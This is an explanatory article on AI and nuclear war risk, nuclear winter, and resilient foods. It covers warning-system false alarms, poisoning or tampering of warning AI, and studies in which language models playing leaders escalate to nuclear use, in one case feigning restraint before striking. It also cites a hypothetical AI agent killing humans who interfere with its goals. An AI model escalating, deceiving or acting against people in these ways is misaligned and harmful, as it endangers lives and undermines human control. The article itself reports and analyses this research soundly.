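# AI-triggered nuclear war, nuclear winter and the case for resilient foods

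## The proposed link between AI risk and food preparedness

Resilient foods are foods and production methods that people could scale up quickly if ordinary farming failed. Examples are seaweed, cold-tolerant crops, and single-cell protein, which comes from microbes grown in tanks on natural gas, hydrogen or sugar. Researchers have studied these foods mainly for abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios, in which a nuclear war, large volcanic eruption or asteroid impact suddenly reduces the sunlight reaching the ground for years. By 2025, some of these researchers were also presenting food preparedness as a response to risks from artificial intelligence.

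The argument is that AI raises the chance of nuclear war, and that the fires of a large nuclear war could send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun for years and ruin harvests, even in countries that no missile had hit. Most of the world's people would probably survive the explosions and then run out of food, and resilient foods could keep many of them alive. Some of the harm that AI might do would therefore come from hunger, and planning for food shortages would reduce it.

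### Where the argument comes from

The main proponent of this link is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that Ray Taylor and the engineer David Denkenberger founded in 2017 to work on food supply after global catastrophes. Its research manager, Juan García Martínez, made the case in an online appeal for donations on 18 November 2025, *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience* (JuanGarcia, 2025). He argued that geopolitical shifts and tensions from the AI race may make nuclear war more likely, and that AI may already be used in nuclear weapons systems and decisions. He called for a "multilayered defense against AI risk" that includes the resilience of society at large.

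Nuclear war is only one of the AI dangers in that appeal. García Martínez also had in mind AI-enabled cyberattacks on electricity and industry, and engineered pandemics or crop diseases. These could cut the food supply without reducing sunlight, and they call for partly different preparations, such as backup communications. Foods that grow in cold and dim light, or without light, are a response to AI risk mainly because AI could trigger a nuclear war.

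The connection to AI is newer than the work on food, which Denkenberger and the engineer Joshua Pearce started as a field with a book in 2014. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) brought AI into the discussion, but treated AI safety as a rival use of the same money. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, mentions rapid AI progress in one sentence as a possible contributor to nuclear war risk. *ALLFED emergency appeal* (Denkenberger, 2025) is a little more specific, saying that AI may heighten nuclear tensions, speed up arms races and make miscalculation more likely. ALLFED was by then losing funding to AI safety, so it had a reason to stress the connection. The connection may still be real, but these texts assert it in only a line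 or two, and the support for it has to come from people who study nuclear weapons.

### How AI bears on nuclear war

Nuclear deterrence works when a state refrains from attacking because it expects the harm from nuclear retaliation to outweigh anything it could gain. The threat is credible only if the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. States try to secure it by hiding submarines at sea and moving missile launchers around on land.

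A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has a motive to use them early. It may adopt launch on warning, which means retaliating on evidence of incoming missiles before any have landed. Leaders then have minutes to decide, and if the evidence is wrong, they could start a nuclear war. That evidence reaches them through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures a state uses to detect attacks and order nuclear use.

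AI could undermine the stability between nuclear powers in several ways. The fullest recent account is the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which drew on workshops with more than 300 participants. The federation, a think tank founded by atomic scientists in 1945, argues that this stability has rested on credible deterrence, signals that each side can read, and enough time to think. An opaque or mistaken output from an AI system can lead one side to take a malfunction for hostile intent. Faster analysis leaves less time for checking and makes delay look like weakness. If one power acquired superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals might find it harder to maintain their ability to retaliate. Fear of that outcome could do damage even before it happens, because a state that expects a rival to gain a permanent lead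 may try to disrupt the rival's AI infrastructure first. An armed attack of this kind, made to stop a future advantage when there are no signs of an imminent attack, is called a preventive strike.

The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) likewise ranks the integration of AI into NC3 as the most serious long-term risk of military AI. The idea that AI endangers nuclear stability therefore has support beyond ALLFED. However, these organisations reason about how AI could lead to nuclear war and do not measure how much it has changed the likelihood of one. The Federation of American Scientists adds that safeguards in nuclear command remain robust in many contexts.

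Much of the federation's discussion of nuclear worst cases also concerns terrorists who use AI to plan attacks with radioactive material or on nuclear facilities. Such attacks could cause panic and lasting economic damage, but they would not burn dozens of cities. The food argument holds only if AI increases the chance of a nuclear war that burns enough cities to darken the sky.

### Lost sunlight and the foods meant to replace it

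Soot can stay in the stratosphere for years because this dry layer lies above the weather, whereas rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere fairly soon. Scientists use the term "nuclear winter" for the cooling, darkening and drying that would follow. It is one kind of abrupt sunlight reduction scenario. A volcanic winter works in much the same way, with sulphates in place of soot.

Researchers measure the soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes, and count only what reaches the stratosphere. Studies commonly consider amounts from 5 Tg, for a regional war, to 150 Tg, for an all-out war between the largest nuclear powers. The amount depends on how many weapons explode, what they hit, how well the targets burn and how high the smoke climbs, so two analysts can assume the same war and still reach very different estimates. It matters how much soot a claim about nuclear winter assumes,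 because a food plan that copes with 5 Tg may fail at 150 Tg.

García Martínez and colleagues set three conditions for a resilient food. The method must be able to feed a significant part of the world's population reliably. Its output must hold up during the catastrophe, when sunlight, inputs and perhaps electricity are scarce. Production must also grow fast enough to be available before stored food runs out, which would take months rather than years. This last condition rules out many technologies, such as one that works well but needs five years of factory building.

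Some of the most useful measures in the same review require no new foods, such as giving people the grain that now goes to livestock and biofuel plants, and keeping international trade open. Food preparedness in the broad sense also covers these measures and the plans and agreements that would put them into effect.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Risk researchers use the term "defence in depth" for relying on several safeguards, each of which can fail. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* gives the example of a building where safety rules make a fire unlikely, alarms and extinguishers help stop one early, and an evacuation plan limits the damage if the building burns anyway.

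The version behind most of this literature comes from three Oxford researchers, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They divide the path to extinction into three stages with a defence at each. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens. Response lowers the chance that a catastrophe, once under way, becomes global. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If *c* is the probability that a given danger gets past prevention, *g* the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* the probability that it then gets past resilience, the probability of extinction from that danger is

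*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

Halving any of the three factors halves *p*, so a funder should ask which one it can halve most cheaply. Because the easy gains on any one factor run out, a large budget should usually be split among all three.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify secure food production as resilience in their example of an asteroid strike. It could also count as response, because feeding billions of people stops a disaster from growing, and they accept that the boundaries between the categories are not sharp. Writers on AI policy tend to use "resilience" more loosely, for whatever limits the harm after prevention has failed, which clearly includes food preparedness.

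In either sense, resilience helps only if some people survive. Two of the paper's examples illustrate this. In one, a false alarm triggers a nuclear war, and the nuclear winter that follows leaves the land unable to feed people. The danger is to the human habitat, and a substitute source of food addresses it directly. In the other, an AI agent kills humans to keep them from interfering with its objectives. Seaweed farms would not protect survivors from such an agent, which would search for them and could foresee their plans and act against them.

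Food preparedness can address only some of the harms people fear from AI. It would make no difference if AI killed everyone directly, or if AI caused harm that left harvests intact, such as rigged elections or mass unemployment. It could help only if people survived but lost their food supply, so the case for treating it as a response to AI risk depends on how likely such outcomes are.

Food might still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. Survivors of a famine could lose the institutions and skills that a complex society depends on, fail to rebuild, and die out in a later disaster that an intact civilisation would have survived. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take this possibility seriously but call its likelihood an open question.

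ALLFED is right that others also want resilience to AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sets out a framework for avoiding, defending against and remedying AI harms, with election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control as its examples. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 gives resilience a critical role, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The summary lists stronger infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to handle new threats. The Federation of American Scientists' proposals for "when prevention fails" include cyber defence, disease surveillance and crisis communication. None of these lists includes food, which is largely ALLFED's own addition as an answer to AI risk. Founders Pledge comes closest, with general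 disaster preparedness and a call to reduce vulnerabilities to nuclear war that a hostile AI might exploit.

Defence in depth can't settle the matter by itself either. The Oxford model concerns how to divide money between layers of defence against a given risk, and its creators say it leaves open how to divide money between different risks. It gives someone worried about nuclear winter a reason to fund food as well as diplomacy, but someone worried about a hostile AI also needs an argument showing how much of the danger from AI would come from the loss of sunlight.

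### The chain of probabilities

That further argument takes the form of a chain. The expected number of lives that food preparation would save from AI-caused nuclear famine is

P(war) × P(soot | war) × P(famine | war and soot) × *L*.

The vertical bar means "given that". P(war) is the probability, over some period, of a large nuclear war that would not have happened without AI. P(soot | war) is the probability that such a war puts a severe load of soot into the stratosphere. P(famine | war and soot) is the probability that mass famine follows if nobody has prepared. *L* is the number of people preparation would save in that famine. The amount of soot could vary, and a full calculation would add up the results for each level, but the simple product shows which quantities the argument depends on.

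P(war) is the hardest term to estimate because it is the difference AI makes to the chance of war, and nobody can observe the world without AI. AI might also prevent some wars, for instance by giving leaders a clearer picture of events, so the net difference could be small or even negative. A related quantity is the attributable fraction, the share of a risk that would disappear if one cause, here AI, were removed. If half of all nuclear war risk were attributable to AI, half of the benefit of food preparedness in nuclear winters would count as a response to AI. The rest would still be a good reason to prepare, though unrelated to AI.

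Each later term is also disputed. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a submission to a United Nations scientific panel written with input from ALLFED, reports that, given the estimates of how readily modern cities burn, nuclear winter could be anything from impossible to guaranteed. Jehn finds that neither physics nor current technology prevents people from producing enough food. The difficulties are in trade, distribution and cooperation after a nuclear war, which researchers have barely studied.

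*L* is easy to overstate. It should count only the people saved by advance preparation, and some adaptation would happen without any plan. García Martínez and colleagues, for example, expect high prices to shift grain from livestock to people. *L* also depends on the earlier terms, because a war that burns more cities produces more soot and destroys more of the factories, ports and power stations that a food programme would need. An estimate of lives saved in a volcanic winter, with industry intact everywhere, therefore cannot be applied to a nuclear winter without adjustment.

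Because the terms multiply, the whole argument is weak if AI hardly changes the chance of war, if cities burn poorly, or if the food never reaches the hungry. If AI has little effect on nuclear war, resilient foods would no longer be a response to AI risk, but they would still be valuable against volcanoes and wars with other causes. If the foods can't be scaled up or distributed, they would be of little use in any of these disasters.

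## AI in missile warning and the risk of false alarms

AI could most directly start a nuclear war through a false alarm in a state that is ready to launch on warning. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) call a war that starts this way inadvertent, as distinct from an accidental launch, in which the safeguards on a weapon fail, and a deliberate first strike by leaders who know what is happening. The danger is decades older than modern AI, and warning systems already have defences against it, which AI could improve or undo.

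### From sensor to leader

The United States watches for missiles with two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detect a rocket's hot exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars later detect the missile in flight. A glint of sunlight may look like exhaust to a satellite, but it won't return a radar echo, so a false alarm on one sensor is unlikely to appear on the other. The military calls this cross-check dual phenomenology. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes it as a requirement that two different information sources confirm an incoming ballistic missile before US forces retaliate.

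Barrett and colleagues describe how the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, handles signs of an attack. When one sensor system indicates an attack, operators hold a missile display conference and investigate. If a second system corroborates the first, NORAD calls a threat assessment conference. If it then has high confidence in the threat, which normally requires confirmation by more than one radar, it calls a missile attack conference and briefs the president and the defense secretary. Their decision on whether to launch must come before the incoming warheads could prevent a coordinated response.

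Almost all alarms are resolved early in the review process. From 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year, but no more than two threat assessment conferences in any year. Barrett and colleagues know of no US missile attack conference.

How long leaders have depends on where the missiles come from and how much evidence they wait for. Barrett and colleagues use these estimates, in minutes, with the range in brackets:

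| Warning | Both kinds of sensor must agree | One kind is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, US leaders deciding | 15 (8–23) | 20 (15–26) |
| Land-based missiles, Russian leaders deciding | 11 (2–20) | 16 (9–23) |
| Submarine missiles, US leaders deciding | 0 (0–3) | 3 (0–6) |
| Submarine missiles, Russian leaders deciding | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) |

Waiting for the second kind of sensor takes about five minutes when the missiles are launched from land. Barrett and colleagues therefore assume that both countries wait for it in calm periods but not in a crisis, though analysts disagree about what the countries actually do.

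The cross-check may weaken in a crisis for another reason. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (the current assessment of how likely an attack is). Any two of these justified high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so a false alarm from a single sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. Even a sensor that stopped working might count as a sign of attack, because saboteurs could have disabled it.

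### False alarms from 1979 to 1995

On 9 November 1979 the main US command centres all received warning of what appeared to be an all-out Soviet strike on command posts, bombers and land-based missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Bomber crews went to their planes and at least ten fighters took off. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, later reported that someone had accidentally fed test data into the live warning system. Many accounts attribute the error to a training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, based on declassified records, points to routine testing of an overworked computer system. The Pentagon's investigator never managed to reproduce the failure, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*

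Three more false warnings followed within ten days in 1980. In a memo to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown traced them all to one component of the NORAD computer system (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980). The faulty chip cost 46 cents. The first warning, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. The second, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour, and Kimball (2019) writes that a military assistant woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 2,200 Soviet missiles. Accounts differ on whether that call came then or in November 1979. Engineers changed the software to catch a repeat of the error, but it did not immediately recognise a similar error on 6 June, and some bomber crews started their engines again.

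The faults of 1979 and 1980 arose in the computers that processed and passed on warnings, so having two kinds of sensor did not prevent the false alarms. It did help officers end them, because they could check the sensors directly and saw nothing unusual. When the memo became public, Time reported that Brown had conceded that the automated parts of the system might occasionally mislead, but had assured Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information.

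In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook unusual sunlight passing through clouds for the launch of five American missiles (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles, and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He judged the warning a false alarm and did not report an attack.

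In January 1995, Russian operators detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled a Trident missile launched from a submarine. This is the only case Barrett and colleagues know of in which warnings of this kind led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. Russia's leaders held back, and further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The sensors had correctly detected a rocket, so more accurate detection would not prevent this sort of error unless the system could also identify the rocket's purpose.

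### What AI does in warning systems

Warning systems have long used some automation, and simpler forms of AI already run in areas including early-warning sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators have fewer false tracks to examine. AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or detect broken sensors from odd patterns in their readings.

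The Pentagon now wants to combine the data as well. Its office for commercial technology, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), has asked companies for AI that fuses radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, has a deadline of 24 September 2026. The system must produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Its alerts should include confidence scores and be able to feed "automated workflows" as well as human analysts.

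*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the project as part of missile defence, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. DIU does not mention nuclear retaliation, but missile defence and nuclear warning use some of the same satellites and radars, and combined sensor data produced for one could easily inform the other. DIU requires transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from. If contractors deliver both, an officer could still trace an alert to a particular sensor.

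There is little public evidence about nuclear systems themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. But he thought AI would almost certainly enter neighbouring systems, and warned that leaders might not know it had shaped what they were told. His view of NC3 is hard to reconcile with the federation's account of AI in warning sensors, unless he meant only newer and more capable systems.

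### China's early-warning counterstrike

China is building its own form of launch on warning, known as early warning counterstrike. It has the large radars and infrared satellites that a dual phenomenology rule would require, but Richter and Tom think that it probably has no such rule and that the Chinese military hopes to control false alarms with better technology instead.

The evidence comes from official texts and technical journals. Chinese strategists stress reaction speed, and an official at a missile-force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, whereas American analysts worried more about false alarms. Researchers with military ties have published methods for combining measurements from several sensors to automatically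 judge whether an object is a ballistic missile.

Sensor fusion smooths out noise, keeps working if one sensor fails and saves time. However, the combined result can make it hard to tell which sensors detected what. With only minutes to decide, operators may act on one high-confidence output when they would otherwise have waited for two separate systems to agree.

The case against China's system is circumstantial. Officers might treat its fused outputs only as advice and still check each sensor, and Richter and Tom accept that they can't be highly confident because the system is secret. They also think China is unlikely to automate retaliation. In 2021, a Chinese expert writing in the military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate it.

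### What a second sensor is worth

Dual phenomenology protects a country only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on this:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the chance that an attack begins in a given hour is one in a million. A sensor detects a real attack 99% of the time, and in an hour without an attack it gives a false alarm with probability one in 1,000. If that one sensor raises an alarm, the probability of a real attack is

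(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001.

Even if a sensor is right 99.9% of the time when no attack is under way, about 999 in 1,000 of its alarms will be false, because attacks are so much rarer than errors.

A warning system could add a second sensor of the same quality and wait for both to give an alarm. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm in the same hour with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The chance that a double alarm is real rises to about 49%.

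Suppose instead that one AI model interprets the data from both sensors. It was trained on the same simulated attacks for both, so a single gap in its training could make it misread both. It might also treat a satellite alert as a reason to read an ambiguous radar echo as a missile. If the share of the first sensor's false alarms that coincide with a false alarm on the second rises from one in a thousand to one in ten, double false alarms become a hundred times more common.

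| Invented case | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9 a year | 0.1% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | One in 114 years | 49% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | One in 11 years | 9% |
| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms shared | One in 14 months | 1% |
| Two sensors, all false alarms shared | 9 a year | 0.1% |

Leaders could allow for the overlap if they knew about it. The greater danger is that they would still treat the sensors as independent and mistake a 1% chance of attack for a 50% chance.

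A better filter might not make up for this. If the AI cuts each sensor's false alarms tenfold, to one in 10,000 an hour, but a tenth of them are shared, double false alarms become ten times more common than they were with two worse but independent sensors. The overlap would have to fall to 1% for double false alarms to be as rare as before. Testing each part separately would miss the problem, because each sensor would perform much better than it did before.

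The probability that leaders assign to an attack before any alarm matters just as much. In a crisis, they might put the chance of attack in a given hour at one in 1,000. An alarm from a single sensor would then raise it to 50%, and two independent alarms would raise it to 99.9%. AI could therefore make a false alarm more dangerous by producing false intelligence that makes an attack seem likely beforehand, even if it doesn't affect the sensors.

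Something similar has happened with conventional forces. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how US forces prepared in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, to board a Chinese ship that was supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Planes were already in the air when officials checked the intelligence report and found that an analyst had prepared it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

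### How AI could raise the risk

No country has records of a real nuclear missile attack, so a model must learn to recognize one from test flights and simulations. Engineers can measure how often the model gives false alarms in quiet years, but not how often it would miss an attack. A military that fears a miss may make the system more sensitive and accept more false alarms. Messmer adds that there is also little data on nuclear crises, so a system trained on other crises could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

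The data would also be least familiar during a crisis, when aircraft and missile launchers would be moving in unusual numbers and jamming might degrade the sensors. A neural network, which learns patterns from examples instead of following written rules, can classify an input with high confidence even when it is unlike anything in its training data. The sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm was an unexpected input of this kind for a much simpler system. Petrov could reason that five missiles made no sense as a first strike, but a classifier trained only to recognise rocket exhaust could not make that inference.

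Deliberate deception is harder to assess. The Federation of American Scientists warns that an adversary could corrupt training data, plant hidden flaws in the code or craft inputs that distort the analysis. A state planning an attack would use these methods to hide its missiles. It would have little reason to trick a nuclear power into detecting an attack from its territory, since it would suffer the retaliation, but a terrorist group or a third country might have a reason to do so. Tampering meant only to blind the sensors could also cause a false alarm if officers treated the outage as the start of an attack.

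Operators may also trust the machine too much. Shanahan expects this tendency, called automation bias, to be worse under stress and time pressure. Messmer recalls that the US Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though humans were supervising it. A system that is nearly always right may be especially hard to doubt, because operators get so little practice in overruling it. Operators can also ignore a system that is right, as Saltini and Pan (2024) point out in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launches do not deal with either problem.

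Faster processing can shorten deliberation if commanders come to expect an answer as soon as the system produces one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) questions whether human control means much once people need AI to keep up.

### How AI could lower the risk

The same speed could also give leaders longer to think. AI can't slow a missile down, but it can shorten the time operators need to recognise a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues assume that the times taken to resolve single-sensor alarms follow an exponential distribution. If the average is *y* minutes and leaders must decide within *w* minutes, the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline is

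e^(−*w*/*y*).

Their central value for *y*, the average time needed to resolve a false alarm, is 3.5 minutes. In a crisis, US leaders facing an apparent submarine attack would have about 3.25 minutes, so 40% of false alarms would remain unresolved. If AI halved the average time, that share would fall to 16%. Russian leaders would have 16 minutes against land-based missiles, and the same improvement would reduce their share from 1% to about 0.01%. Against submarine missiles, their share would stay at 100% because they have effectively no time. Faster analysis therefore helps least with the shortest warnings, which are among the most dangerous.

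If AI reduced the number of false tracks, operators would have fewer alarms to investigate, and a program that monitors the equipment might catch a failing component before it causes a false alarm. Messmer and Agahi both think such uses could reduce the risk of escalation. The benefit is probably most reliable where AI only examines one sensor at a time or checks the equipment, and people can still compare the satellite and radar results themselves.

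### The risk before AI

Barrett and colleagues modeled inadvertent war between the United States and Russia before the current wave of AI, so their work provides a baseline. They built a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a large one. It starts from ordinary false alarms, from single-sensor alarms that operators fail to resolve during a crisis, and from acts of nuclear terrorism that resemble an attack by the other country. War follows only if officials pass the alarm up to the leaders and the leaders decide to launch.

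If events of type *i* occur *x*ᵢ times a year, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of each further condition *j* that must hold, the yearly rate of inadvertent war is

*x* = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ × Πⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ),

and the probability of at least one such war in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*xt*). The false-alarm rates come from the US figures for 1977 to 1983, which the model applies to both countries. The most likely chance of a US–Russian crisis is 2% a year, based on one Cuban Missile Crisis in 50 years, and each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days.

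Two versions of the model gave these yearly probabilities:

| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02%–7% |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001%–5% |

The weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch on a false alarm. Nobody has done so, and only the Norwegian rocket case comes close. From that single case, the statistical method estimates an average launch probability of one in three during calm periods, and the model uses an average of one in two in a crisis. These figures mostly reflect how little is known. If the true risk had been 2% a year, the chance of an inadvertent war in the 37 years the model covers would have been 53%. At 0.9%, it would have been 28%. The absence of such a war therefore favours the lower estimates without ruling out the higher ones. Barrett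 and colleagues also suspect that they overstated the chance of a crisis, but the model leaves out many ways the system could fail.

The model's result on decision time is more useful for judging AI. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk in the first version would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, because leaders would have longer to decide. AI that saved several minutes might have a similar benefit. But the model treats false alarms as independent random events, and a flaw in a shared AI system could set off several at once. The 90% range in the first version also spans a factor of 350, so AI could double or halve the risk and the result would still be well within the uncertainty. P(war), the first term in the argument for food preparedness, therefore has no reliable estimate for wars started by AI false alarms. A US–Russian war would be the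 kind that argument is concerned with, since the two countries have by far the largest arsenals.

Saltini and Pan would like governments to set a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental launch, as regulators do for nuclear reactors, and design their systems to meet it. They suggest keeping the risk below one in ten million a year, counting launches on false data as accidental. To estimate the risk, analysts would start from an event such as an AI system inventing threat data, then multiply the probabilities that backup systems miss the error and that operators fail to check the source. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate, which doesn't include AI, is 90,000 times the suggested limit. Saltini and Pan concede that nobody may be able to calculate the risk with confidence, but think the attempt would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

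The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security non-profit, proposes that fail-safe reviews take account of AI. These periodic, independent reviews examine whether a country's nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaves largely as designed and that engineers can test it adequately, but these assumptions may not hold for AI. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing AI together with its operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such a test could include a false warning based on combined sensor data, to see whether the operators still check the separate sensors, as officers did in 1979.

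## AI advice, deception and speed in a nuclear crisis

Leaders could also choose nuclear war while every warning system works correctly. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might have drafted the options they are considering. A forged video might convince them that an enemy is about to strike, or a conventional war might move faster than they can follow. In each case a human would still give the order, but AI would have shaped what that person believed or how long they had to think.

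### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the evidence on AI advice comes from games in which language models play national leaders. In an influential 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues, every model tested was prone to sudden escalation. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, set three models against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. The crises included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

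Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers showing their rank. Occasionally a random accident replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

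The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons, or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes, or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

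These games were less violent than the publicity suggested. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, but signals involve no explosions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an essay otherwise sceptical of such studies, reports this as the models reaching for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule pushed a lesser choice to the top of the scale. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. The figures for tactical weapons may also be too high, because the scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above the use of tactical weapons, so a model could pass the tactical threshold just by making a threat.

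GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. It passed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without deadlines and lost every match against another model. When there was a deadline, it passed the threshold in every game and won six of eight matches. In one of these matches, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then ordered nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. An accident turned the strikes into all-out war against Gemini, which had predicted a conventional mobilisation. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them, but leaders in a real crisis may well believe that time is running out.

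The models also never made a concession in more than 300 turns of play, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. They de-escalated only by reducing the violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models single questions rather than having them play a game. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about escalation in which a model advises a nuclear-armed state to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers varied which real country the model advised and sometimes added statements that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. They put every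 version to eight models five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. On average, the models recommended threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since some states do have doctrines that threaten early nuclear use. The added sentences raised the rate for three models, by at most eight percentage points.

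The models' answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two officers who asked the same question could get opposite advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

Nuclear use seems common in Payne's games and rare in the benchmark, although GPT-5.2 took part in both. Part of the explanation is probably repetition. If a model has probability *p* of choosing an action on each turn, and the turns are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in *n* turns is

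1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. Over 16 turns, a 2% chance of nuclear use per turn gives a 28% chance of use at least once, and an 8% chance of a nuclear threat or use per turn gives a 74% chance of at least one of them. This comparison is rough, because turns in a real game depend on one another and Payne's models faced an opponent who escalated back. But it suggests that a model whose single answers look safe could still be a dangerous adviser over a long crisis.

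### Whether users can restrain the models

Some of this behaviour may be easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a version of the Rivera wargame in which one model plays eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chooses from 27 actions, which score from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each set-up ten times.

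Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Making the model write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57%, to 2.76. A similar instruction to balance objectives against risks cut it by 28%, and a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

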